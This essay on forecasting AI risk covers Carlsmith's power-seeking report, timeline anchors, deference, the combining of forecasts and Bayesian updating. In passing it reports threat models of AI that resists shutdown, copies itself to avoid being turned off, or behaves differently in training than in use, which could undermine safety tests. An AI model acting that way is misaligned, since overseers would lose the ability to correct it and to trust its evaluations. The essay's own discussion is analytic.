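Carlsmith warned readers not to put much weight on his numbers. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a forum discussion of his report, he said that trying low and high values for all the premises gave totals from 0.1% to 40%. Surprisingly little disagreement about each premise can produce this 400-fold range. Six premises at 32% each give 0.1%, and six at 86% each give 40%.

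### Carlsmith's correction

Soon after he published the report, Carlsmith decided that 5% was too low. He had put 65% on people being able to build APS systems. Dividing 5% by 65% gives about 8%, so his numbers implied about 92% confidence in avoiding catastrophe if people could build them. When he imagined facing machines that outperform humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that. By May 2022 his estimate was above 10%. If he kept the 65%, his new estimate implied a risk above 15% once people can build APS systems.

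The multiplication was correct, but he didn't believe one of its implications. Anyone can run the same check on every row of the last column. For example, Carlsmith's numbers imply that after power-seeking AI has done $1 trillion of damage, there is still a 62% chance that things will turn out all right. A forecaster who finds that too hopeful should raise the probabilities of the premises below that row, or lower them if it seems too gloomy.

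Carlsmith's feelings don't prove that his new number is better. He himself raised the objection that fear can mislead, giving the example of a nervous flyer who becomes surer of a crash once she is on the plane. She shouldn't raise her estimate in advance to match. Carlsmith trusts his future self more on AI because he will have seen much more evidence by then. Someone who knows she panics easily has less reason to trust her future self.

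### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some of Carlsmith's critics thought the six-step method itself was the problem. They had in mind what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so the more steps an argument has, the less likely its conclusion will seem. Someone who gives every step 80% gets 51% from three steps, 26% from six and 11% from ten, whatever the subject.

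A related error is to judge each step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose a disaster requires three failures: a company builds a misaligned system, releases it, and then can't shut it down. There is a 50% chance that the industry is careless, in which case each failure is 90% likely, and a 50% chance that it is careful, in which case each is 10% likely. Taken separately, each failure has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The right answer is 36.5%, because the failures tend to happen together. The first failure is strong evidence that the industry is careless, so the second should get 82%, and the third, given both, 89%.

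One participant in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* suggested that when several steps have a common cause, such as how competently people are trying to achieve something, it is better to estimate that cause directly. In this example, a forecaster would learn more by studying how careless the industry is than by adjusting the estimates for the three failures one by one.

The conclusion can also be true when one of the premises is false. Somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release a misaligned one by accident. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In the forum discussion he said only that he didn't think they made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10%.

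Carlsmith accepted that these biases exist but replied that a short argument can also mislead, because one broad claim can hide several conditions that must all hold. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak reassurance, since he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. The product is 4.6%, slightly below the original 5.1%. It should be at least as high, because the short version no longer requires strong incentives, but the difference is small enough to be due to rounding.

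Forecasters with good records also often split questions into steps, according to one participant in the discussion, though the longest chain they remembered using had four. In geopolitics, this corrects a tendency to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. People who read about a clash between two countries may immediately think of war, but working through the steps that would lead from the clash to a war usually lowers their estimate.

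Another critic made the broader complaint that if the claim is true, a careful study of it shouldn't end with 94% confidence that it is false. Carlsmith answered with the example of Bob, who has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions. Today's evidence is the same whether Bob's next prediction will be right or wrong, so a sensible person should bet against him even if he is about to be right. This is a good answer to the general complaint, because even well-calibrated forecasters give low probabilities to some claims that come true.

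The bias towards low numbers also depends on what the tree describes. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith frames the goal as avoiding a catastrophe, when it should be reaching a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Suppose that reaching such a state takes four achievements, each 80% likely if the earlier ones succeed. The chance of all four is 41%, which leaves a 59% chance of never getting there. In this tree, the same reluctance to go above 80% makes the forecast more pessimistic.

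A forecaster can check her estimates by building the tree twice, once as a path to disaster and once as a path to safety, with fresh estimates each time. Carlsmith's appendix includes positive versions of his premises, but he got their probabilities by subtracting his earlier numbers from 100%, so the results were bound to agree. If her two trees give 5% and 59%, she should first check whether failing to reach lasting safety would mean catastrophe by her deadline. If it would, at least one set of numbers doesn't match what she believes.

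Dividing the argument differently can also bring out questions that an earlier division left in the background. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) covers much the same argument as Carlsmith, but has a separate claim about whether some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and know whether they are in training or in use. Its readers are more likely to ask whether safety tests can be trusted.

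### Three anchors for a timeline

A model of timelines needs growth rates as well as probabilities. The AI Futures Project's model first estimates how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an automated coder would require. The date then depends on how quickly effective compute grows. The group originally used METR's time horizons to estimate this requirement. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two other methods, and they call all three "anchors".

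The time-horizon anchor assumes that AI becomes an automated coder when it can complete coding tasks of a certain length. Nobody knows what length that is, or whether any finite length would be enough. People also disagree about how much faster than exponentially the horizon will grow as effective compute increases, and different assumptions about this can change the forecast date enormously.

The second anchor is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the group extrapolates the uplift minus 1. In the simplest version, this difference doubles at a constant rate until the uplift is high enough for an automated coder. Kokotajlo's median inputs in August were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which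 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one of his inputs at a time.

| Inputs | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Automated coder requires an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The group prefers this anchor because the required uplift is much less uncertain than the required time horizon. The full model gives a required uplift of 32, while Kokotajlo assumed 20, and the difference changes the forecast by only four months. Today's uplift affects the forecast far more, and nobody has measured it well. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April 2026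 survey, Anthropic employees' estimates averaged 4. These two sources alone give dates ranging from September 2027 to spring 2030.

The doubling time comes partly from the same kind of survey. Anthropic employees' estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that the gain (the amount above 1) doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Employees may well exaggerate how much AI helps them. This doesn't affect the doubling time if they always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, but if the exaggeration is growing, the true trend is slower. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

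The third anchor is revenue. In an April discussion of its forecasts, the AI Futures Project suggested one test: whether AI for coding would soon earn more than all software engineers combined. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it is a good guide only if customers' spending rises in step with what AI can do. A price war could hold revenue down while AI improves, and a rush of new customers could raise it even if AI doesn't improve.

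Each author chose weights for the three anchors, and the model uses them to combine the anchors into one forecast. The weights make little difference when the anchors roughly agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an automated coder by the end of 2028 is 60% based on uplift, 50% based on time horizons and 40% based on revenue. Weights of 50%, 30% and 20% give a combined 53%, and swapping the weights on uplift and revenue gives 47%.

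In August the anchors roughly agreed, which surprised Lifland and colleagues and somewhat encouraged them. This is less encouraging than agreement between three separate models would be, because the anchors determine only how much effective compute an automated coder needs, and the same people chose the inputs for all of them.

The final forecasts were also much further apart than the anchors. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027, Lifland's was January 2030, and their colleague Brendan Halstead's was January 2029. Lifland gave a 10% chance to dates after October 2070, while Kokotajlo gave the same chance to dates after April 2030.

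These forecasts were soon out of date. In August, even Kokotajlo gave a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) updated their forecasts in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The agreement between the anchors in August did not mean the forecast was stable.

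### What a model leaves out

A model can omit something important even if all its numbers are sensible. In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, Lukas Gloor describes several of his own omissions. During the Covid pandemic, he expected countries with and without lockdowns to differ much more than they did, because he hadn't allowed for people choosing to stay home once hospitals filled up. On AI, he didn't foresee that a product like ChatGPT would suddenly make the public and politicians take the risks more seriously. He also didn't foresee how readily companies would connect AI to the internet, after years of debate about whether a dangerous system could escape from a sealed computer.

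Gloor thinks that in each of these misses, the forecaster predicts one quantity well but forgets that its growth will change everything around it. The resulting forecast is inconsistent. In his Covid example, the forecaster imagines a world where everyone knows somebody with the virus and the hospitals are overflowing, yet people go on eating in restaurants as usual.

He admits that this may be hindsight, and readers of the post disputed some of it. One pointed out that in 2015 Sotala and Yampolskiy had already discussed companies' financial incentives to release ever more capable AI. Another saw a simpler pattern, "sleepwalk bias", in which people who imagine disasters underestimate how strongly others will react to danger. This explains Gloor's mistakes about Covid and ChatGPT well, but not the one about the internet, where companies were less cautious than people had imagined. A third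 reader thought the main oversight was failing to foresee that AI would spread because it was cheap, before it was good, and fill the world with mediocre art.

Gloor tentatively suggests writing a detailed scenario as a remedy. He would also ask how society and technology will have changed by the time AI is close to transforming the world, what he might later regret missing, and what early signs would show that a trend was changing.

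In the uplift model, for example, Kokotajlo's inputs give an uplift of 20 in May 2028. In a scenario for that month, software engineers at the leading companies work 20 times as fast as they would without AI. Their experiments still need chips, so they may spend much of their time waiting for results. Many programmers elsewhere are probably worried about their jobs, and politicians have noticed. The forecaster can then ask whether her growth rate allows for the shortage of chips, and whether anyone has passed a law in response.

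The AI Futures Project's August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they deliberately leave out a strong public reaction, which Gloor failed to foresee in two of his cases. The group has also found omissions in its own model. In August, Lifland and colleagues changed it to account for companies' need to train a new AI system before they can benefit from better software, which lowered the model's probability of very fast progress after the automated coder.

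Scenarios help a forecaster find factors she has missed, but they are bad for estimating probabilities, because each added detail makes a story more vivid and less likely to come true exactly as written. When she finds a new factor this way, she should add it to her tree as a sub-claim and give it a probability there.

### Signs of a poorly founded view

Some views look detailed but have little reasoning to support them. One warning sign is that changing any of the sub-claims wouldn't change the answer. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe from AI at 5%. If she would still say 5% whether alignment turned out to be easy or almost impossible, she isn't basing that number on her sub-claims.

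In the forum discussion, Carlsmith named evidence that would raise his estimate, such as a group of people with a strong record of predicting catastrophes decades ahead putting this one above 5%. Similarly, the AI Futures Project said in April 2026 that its timelines would become much shorter if the time-horizon trend were clearly growing faster than exponentially. It also said that a solid trend in uplift would be better evidence than time horizons, and four months later it adopted uplift as an anchor.

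It is also a bad sign if a view makes all the same predictions as a rival. Carlsmith makes fun of people who say their theory predicts nothing until everyone dies, but who still claim credit whenever something alarming happens. He remembers someone saying in 2018 that they would accept experimental evidence as a reason to worry, but only theoretical arguments as a reason not to. Bayes' rule doesn't allow this, because if an alarming result would increase worry, the absence of one should reduce it, at least slightly.

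Carlsmith thinks some dangers might give little warning, and a person can reasonably believe in one of them. But someone who expects a danger to give little warning can't also count each frightening new model as confirmation of it.

Forecasts that eventually differ a great deal can be hard to tell apart at first. Suppose two forecasters agree that coding uplift was 2 in August 2026, but one expects the gain (uplift minus 1) to double every five months and the other every ten. They predict uplifts of 3.3 and 2.5 for February 2027. Current estimates range from 1.04 to 4, so no existing survey could show which forecaster was right. For August 2027 they predict 6.3 and 3.3, which a good study could probably distinguish. If they write these numbers down now, neither can later claim to have expected whatever the study finds.

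## Using other people's forecasts without counting evidence twice

A forecaster who has built a model will soon find that people she respects disagree with its answer. If she ignores them, she is assuming that they have all missed something, but adjusting her forecast towards each of theirs in turn may count the same evidence many times.

Nanda makes a strong case for listening to other people's views. Like Shah, he thinks a majority vote of five respected alignment researchers would beat the vast majority of people's own views. He predicts the same for adopting the views of one of the five, picked at random, though he thinks neither rule is great. People's own views feel true to them, yet many of those views contradict one another. A timeline also depends on economics, chips, politics and machine learning, and he guesses that nobody is close to being an expert in all of them.

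Taking a majority vote of five researchers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. If all five learned their answers from the same person, the majority is still right only 70% of the time. Shared incentives can also lead to shared errors, since five employees who own stock in the same AI company may all lean the same way. It's also possible that none of the five is good at forecasting, because building AI systems gives little practice at predicting when the next ones will arrive.

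### One report, five readers

Suppose again that a forecaster puts 20% on an automated coder by the end of 2028, and that a report with a likelihood ratio of 4 should take her to 50%. This time she hasn't read the report, but five friends have, and each tells her that the evidence now looks much stronger. If she counts each friend as separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, she multiplies her odds of 1 to 4 by 4 five times and gets 256 to 1, or 99.6%. She should still be at 50%, because all five friends read the same report.

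Friends usually know some things the others don't. If two of the five also ran their own tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, she should count the report once and each test once. Her odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

She also needs to know where each friend started. A reader of Sam Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) proposed that people with no evidence of their own multiply their prior odds by the other person's odds. This goes wrong if the other person didn't start at 50%. Suppose a friend began at 20%, read the report and now says 50%. The friend's new odds are 1 to 1, so multiplying by them changes nothing. Dividing them by the friend's old odds of 1 to 4 recovers the likelihood ratio of 4.

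### Tracing a forecast to its source

Clarke suspected that people in the AI safety community were treating one another's timelines as independent when all their knowledge came from the same ten or so people. This would make them too sure of their dates, because they would mistake repetition of the same views for confirmation.

One reader of his post had seen this happen. In 2018 more than a dozen people told him that AI was about to reach some threshold. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. He traced the belief through a couple of them to Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but the people repeating his forecast had added no evidence of their own.

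For *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke (2023) asked 91 users of two forums where people discuss AI risk whom they relied on. The most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each named at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy came next. Clarke grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. Anyone who averaged the forecasts of these five people would therefore have given one approach three-fifths of the weight, and could have counted an error like Cotra's low figure for algorithmic progress three times.

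The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent even the forums' other users. A commenter on *Deference on AI timelines* also suggested that people may not like to admit they have no view of their own, which would inflate the number who named themselves.

People may defer to someone else's forecast without realizing it. Someone who hears technical reasons why AI is ten years away may think she is weighing the reasons when she is trusting the speaker. A speaker who believes in short timelines may also leave out the best arguments against them. If she couldn't answer an objection without going back to the speaker, she should count the argument as the speaker's opinion.

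### Publishing two numbers

Deference can also lead a forecaster to count her own opinion twice. Suppose Ana's model gives 10% and Ben's gives 40%. Ben respects Ana, so he averages the two and publishes 25%. Ana then averages her 10% with Ben's 25% and gets 17.5%. She meant to give Ben's view half the weight but gave it only a quarter, because his published forecast was already half hers. If Ben had told her his model's 40%, she would have reached 25%.

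Ben can prevent this by publishing his independent impression alongside his final forecast. In a footnote in the discussion of *Broad timelines*, one forecaster gives only probabilities close to his own view, to avoid such cascades. Taking other people's views into account would widen his spread of dates and move his median later. Clarke advises people without a model to say whom they defer to and why. One of his sample answers is from a person who spent half an hour putting numbers into the bio anchors model, got a median of 2030, and admits to not having checked the assumptions.

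Forecasting platforms make it hard to separate a forecaster's own evidence from the community's forecast. In May 2022 DeepMind announced Gato, a single system that could both play games and use language. One Metaculus forecaster said Gato had moved his forecast on an AGI question from 2034 to 2026. The community forecast had been 2042 when his was 2034, and he said he tended to defer to it somewhat. The community forecast is therefore partly a response to its own earlier values, and it contains less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would.

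### Comparing the sources

| Source | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Good record on many settled questions | Mostly short questions, which reward expecting little change |
| AI researchers | Know how the systems work | Little practice at forecasting, and often little knowledge of safety arguments |
| Company leaders | See unreleased systems | Short timelines help them attract money and staff |
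| Forecasting platforms | Public record and quick revisions | Little time per question, and forecasters follow the crowd |
| Independent modellers | Publish assumptions that others can change | Very few people, who often share inputs |

Superforecasters have the best general record, but it may not carry over to questions about the next few decades. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, someone who says 0% has a better record than someone who correctly says 2%, and there is a two-in-three chance that it won't happen in the first 20 years. Even if it happens once in 50 years, as expected, ignoring the danger barely worsens a forecaster's Brier score, which is 0.0200 for the 0% forecast and 0.0196 for the 2% forecast.

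Long-range forecasts have had mixed results. Philip Tetlock, whose research identified superforecasters, found in early work that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. Sempere cites a later study in which experts forecast slow-moving political quantities 25 years ahead and got a Brier score of 0.07. This is encouraging, but expecting little change works better for slow-moving quantities than for others.

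*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that superforecasters deserve more trust than experts on catastrophes. In the 2022 tournament, the third of respondents most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance to a catastrophe with no obvious connection to AI, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. The paper takes this as a sign that some experts are pessimistic about everything, and notes that their work doesn't give them the corrective feedback that superforecasters get from forecasting questions. The pattern is evidence of a general leaning toward pessimism or optimism, but it doesn't show which group leans the wrong way. Superforecasters could also have learned the habit that Sempere worries about from feedback on short-term questions.

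Forecasts also depend on which good forecasters somebody asks. Sempere's own group, Samotsvety, expected more dramatic change from AI than the superforecasters in the tournament did, so "superforecasters think" can refer to quite different numbers.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many had encountered few of the core ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn them. Either way, a researcher's lack of worry isn't evidence against an argument they have never considered.

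Sempere's main complaint about forecasting platforms is that they don't encourage enough effort. Metaculus's scoring encourages people to forecast on many questions, most platforms pay badly or not at all, and scoring rules can discourage forecasters from sharing what they know. Rewards can also bias answers to some questions. A forecaster asked whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth has a reason to answer no, because a prize would be worth much less to her if the answer were yes. Sempere still thinks forecasting does reasonably well compared with alternatives such as relying on books or famous thinkers.

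### The argument over Yudkowsky's record

Few people have influenced opinions on AI risk as much as Yudkowsky, who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) advises readers to give his estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected powerful nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. Two years later, he expected his own small team to build a smarter-than-human AI, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he described a scenario in which a few programmers with little computing power make some discoveries and build an AI that improves itself and takes over the world.

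Garfinkel admitted that he had picked out bad predictions. That selection weakens them as evidence, because anyone who has made bold claims for decades will have some that are embarrassing. He later conceded that he hadn't properly argued for his conclusion about how much weight to give Yudkowsky. The nanotechnology forecast is still some evidence, because it closely resembles the current one about AI.

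Both sides of the 2008 debate got some things wrong. Hanson expected AI to use Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, well before it could use ordinary human writing, and language models have proved him wrong. Christiano thought Yudkowsky had clearly done better on how soon AI would matter. But he thought Yudkowsky's picture of a small team looked even less plausible than in 2008, because AI projects now cost billions of dollars. Another participant replied that OpenAI had about 30 people when it released GPT-2. Ten months later, a reader counted almost 300 names on GPT-4's contributor list, and the participant accepted this as evidence against his view.

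In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, the forum user Jotto999 (2022) complained that Yudkowsky claimed to forecast better than the Metaculus community without having a record to prove it. In the comments, Kokotajlo objected that Yudkowsky had never explicitly claimed a great record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo believed that his own AGI forecasts were also better than Metaculus's, but he thought it reasonable for outsiders to trust Metaculus over either him or Yudkowsky. Another reader pointed out that deciding afterwards whose picture of the world fits events better is far too subjective to count as a track record.

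One critic of Garfinkel's post wanted to correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still give his views a lot of weight. The critic argued that original thinkers will have mixed records, and that many people with clean records have never made a big claim. Suppose Yudkowsky puts 90% on some claim and everyone else puts 10%. If we halve his figure to 45% and give it 30% of the weight, the combined estimate is 20.5%. The critic thought a factor of two would seldom change a decision about funding AI safety work.

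Another researcher replied that such differences could be enormous. To someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000. This is a good reason not to adopt an extreme number outright, but it matters much less once the forecaster has corrected and averaged the number. The same halving and weights turn 99.99% into about 22%, and pandemic prevention keeps 78% of its value. A forecaster can take Yudkowsky's arguments seriously when deciding which dangers to include in her model and still rely more on other people for the probabilities.

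### Eight weeks of argument

If experts disagreed only because they hadn't heard one another's arguments, a long discussion should narrow their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes an eight-week discussion in April and May 2023 between 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31. They read background material, held video calls and looked for cruxes, which were questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

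| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI has severe negative effects within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

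Even the small changes in the first forecast may not have come from the discussion, since many participants gave other reasons for them. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The narrow definition of existential catastrophe, which required extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, explains part of the gap but not most of it. When the institute asked about more than 60% of humanity dying within five years, the medians were 1% and 32%.

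The two groups mainly disagreed about how quickly the world changes and how far to trust long theoretical arguments. The sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But the institute expected one of its top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap by 2030, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. To move the median sceptic from 0.12% to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times more probable if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't.

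Scholars in adversarial collaborations on other subjects also don't often change their minds completely. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported a change in belief, 24% reported none, and about 41% said it was complicated. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of podcast interviews, found that disagreements over AI risk are mostly about causes and predictions, not moral values. Evidence could therefore settle them in principle, although eight weeks of discussion did not.

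One reader of the institute's results thought that an argument is probably weak if it doesn't persuade people chosen for their forecasting record. This is a fair reason to lower a high estimate of the risk, but not to adopt 0.12%, because accuracy in the 2022 tournament had no clear link to beliefs about long-term risk.

Another strong crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. If ten sceptics raise their estimates in 2030, some may be reacting to the same demonstration and others to the sceptics who moved first. An onlooker who treats these as ten independent changes of mind will count the same evidence more than once.

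### Combining the estimates

A forecaster can combine her estimate with other people's in six steps:

1. Write down her own estimate before looking at anyone else's.
2. Check that the others are answering the same question, with the same deadline and conditions.
3. Ask what each forecast rests on, and use independent impressions where people give them.
4. Put forecasts with the same main source into one group, and give the group one number.
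5. Give more weight to groups with a good record on similar questions.
6. Average the odds, and convert the result back into a probability.

To average odds, multiply them together and take the root for the number of groups: the square root for two, the cube root for three. (Adding odds and dividing gives inconsistent answers. For forecasts of 20% and 80%, it puts the chance that the event happens at 68% and the chance that it doesn't also at 68%.)

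Here are some invented forecasts for an automated coder by the end of 2028.

| Group | Forecast | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Her own model | 20% | 0.25 |
| Three colleagues using one published model | 60% | 1.5 |
| A panel of superforecasters | 10% | 0.11 |
| An engineer at an AI company | 40% | 0.67 |

The four odds multiply to about 0.028, and the fourth root gives odds of 0.41, or a probability of 29%. If she had counted the three colleagues separately, she would have got 39%. If she has good reason to trust their model twice as much as each of the other groups, she can count it twice and get 35%.

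An average of forecasts can never be more extreme than the most extreme one, so it is too cautious when people hold separate evidence. In the example of the five friends, the two who ran tests would each have reached 67% alone, but all the evidence together supported 80%. A forecaster should multiply likelihood ratios when she can list the pieces of evidence, and average the forecasts when she knows only people's conclusions.

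The method of averaging matters most when forecasts are very far apart. For the institute's final medians of 0.12% and 20%, taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%, while averaging the probabilities gives 10%. The 10% is right for someone who thinks one of the two groups has the correct probability and considers them equally likely to be that group. The 1.7% makes more sense if both groups are roughly estimating the same probability and each is probably off by some factor. Nobody has shown which description fits AI risk better, so anyone who publishes either number should say how they got it.

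## How far one piece of news should move a forecast

AI releases are frequent, so a combined forecast soon needs updating. When news arrives, the forecaster should estimate how probable it was under each rival hypothesis, allowing for noise in the measurement and for how the news reached her. Bayes' rule then gives the size of the update. Most bad updates happen when forecasters skip these steps and choose a new date because the news seems impressive.

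### A worked update on time horizons

Suppose a forecaster gives 50% each to two hypotheses, that the 50% time horizon doubles every four months and that it doubles every seven. The best model has a horizon of 5.33 hours. Three months later a new one reaches 12 hours. (The forecaster is invented, but the two horizons match METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.)

The horizon has grown by 1.17 doublings. Over three months, the fast trend predicts 0.75 doublings, or a horizon of 9 hours, and the slow trend predicts 0.43, or 7.2 hours. The result is above both predictions, so it is closer to the fast trend's.

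How much this result should count depends on how noisy the measurement is. METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a span of 2.1 doublings. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 95% range is about 3.9 standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation (roughly, the size of a typical error) is 0.54 doublings. The result is 0.42 doublings from the fast prediction and 0.74 from the slow one. At those distances, the bell curve is at 74% and 38% of its full height. The likelihood ratio is about 1.9 in favor of the fast trend, which raises her credence in it from 50% to about 66%.

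That is a modest change for a horizon that more than doubled in a quarter. To reach 95%, she would need noise of about 0.25 doublings, less than half as much.

A forecaster who took the result at face value would conclude that horizons now double every 2.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would grow from 12 hours to a month of work (167 hours) in 10 months, compared with 15 and 27 months under the two original trends. If she instead raises her credence in the faster original trend from 50% to 66%, her expected wait falls only from 20.9 to 19.1 months. She could add the 2.6-month trend as a third hypothesis, but if she had given it 10% beforehand and split the rest equally between the other two, its probability would rise only to about 17%, even though it fits the new result perfectly.

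The example simplifies the noise. Comparing two models involves two measurement errors, which would normally add up to more than 0.54. But both models face the same tasks. If those tasks happen to suit AI unusually well, both horizons come out too long by a similar factor, and the growth between them is about right. The answer depends on how much of the error the two measurements share. (The first column gives the share of the variance, which is the average squared error.)

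| Error in common | Noise in the comparison | Likelihood ratio | Credence in the fast trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 doublings | 1.4 | 58% |
| Half | 0.54 | 1.9 | 66% |
| Four fifths | 0.34 | 5.1 | 84% |
| Nine tenths | 0.24 | 26 | 96% |

The example therefore assumes that half the error is shared. It also assumes that both models were measured equally precisely, which overstates the precision of the second measurement. The range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, and with a range that wide and no shared error, the forecaster would end at only 54%. Even a perfect measurement would leave some noise, because a company can release a model a month early or delay it by two months.

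How the news reached her can matter just as much. Suppose five companies released models that quarter, all on the same trend and with independent errors, and she saw a headline about the best one. The chance that the other four all fell below 12 hours is about 38% on the fast trend and 71% on the slow trend. The ratio of these chances almost exactly cancels the likelihood ratio of 1.9, so she should stay at about 50%. If the headline repeats a measurement she has already used, she should not count it again.

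### How people misjudge the strength of evidence

Few people do this arithmetic, and psychologists and economists have studied what they do instead. Griffin and Tversky (1992), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, distinguished the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) from its weight (how reliable it is). Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, explain the distinction with a coin that favours either heads or tails by 70% to 30%. One person sees 4 heads in 5 flips and another sees 32 heads in 60.

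The second sample is stronger evidence, even though the first looks more convincing because 80% of its flips were heads, against 53% in the second. Only the surplus of heads over tails matters here, and it is 3 in the first sample and 4 in the second. Each surplus head multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone who started at 50% should move to 93% after seeing only the first sample, or to 97% after seeing only the second.

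A spectacular demonstration on five tasks is like a small sample with an extreme result. A long evaluation in which a new model does slightly better than the last one is more like a large sample with a modest result, and it rarely makes the news.

Massey and Wu studied how people notice that a trend has changed. In their first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago watched a computer draw balls from an urn of mostly red balls. Before each draw, the computer might switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue balls. Participants knew the chance of a switch (2% to 20% per draw) and the mix of colours (60/40 to 90/10). After each draw, they stated the probability that the switch had happened, and the researchers paid them for accuracy.

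When switches were common and the colours were informative, a blue ball should have raised the typical estimate by 23 percentage points, but people raised it by about 12. When switches were rare and the colours uninformative, a blue ball should have raised the estimate by about 6 points, but people raised it by 2. People underreacted in 11 of the 12 conditions, and their reactions differed less between kinds of urn than they should have. A second experiment with 32 people, which matched the correct final probabilities across conditions, found the same pattern.

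In the third experiment, 50 people predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have started predicting blue once the probability that the next ball would come from the blue urn passed 50%. They waited until it was about 90% when switches were common and the colours were informative, but started at about 11% when switches were rare and the colours were uninformative. Overall, they changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have.

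News about AI trends probably resembles the second case. If the pace of time horizons has changed once in the seven years since 2019, the chance of a change is about 4% a quarter. The new model in the worked example had a likelihood ratio of 1.9, compared with 1.5 for a single blue ball in the noisiest condition. A forecaster who put a 4% chance on a recent switch to the fast trend, and was otherwise sure of the slow one, should have raised that chance to only about 7% after seeing that model. Real forecasters also have to estimate the chance of a switch and the noise, whereas Massey and Wu showed participants both on the screen.

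*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on how people react to weak and strong signals. In one experiment, 500 people recruited online saw a card from one of two decks, one with more diamonds and one with more spades, and gave the probability that it came from each. The researchers varied how different the decks were. Participants treated very weak signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and very strong signals as about two thirds as strong as they were. They switched from overreacting to underreacting when the card had about a 64% chance of pointing to the right deck, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.8.

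The researchers' proposed explanation is that people usually know which way to move but not how far, so they move by a middling amount. When the researchers repeated the card experiment with unequal starting probabilities, they got much the same result. In another experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning as a game went on. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when a basket says little about who will win, and underreacted in the fourth. Prices in betting and financial markets showed a similar pattern. Prices of options on the American stock market moved too much when the outcome was months away, but not in the last two weeks.

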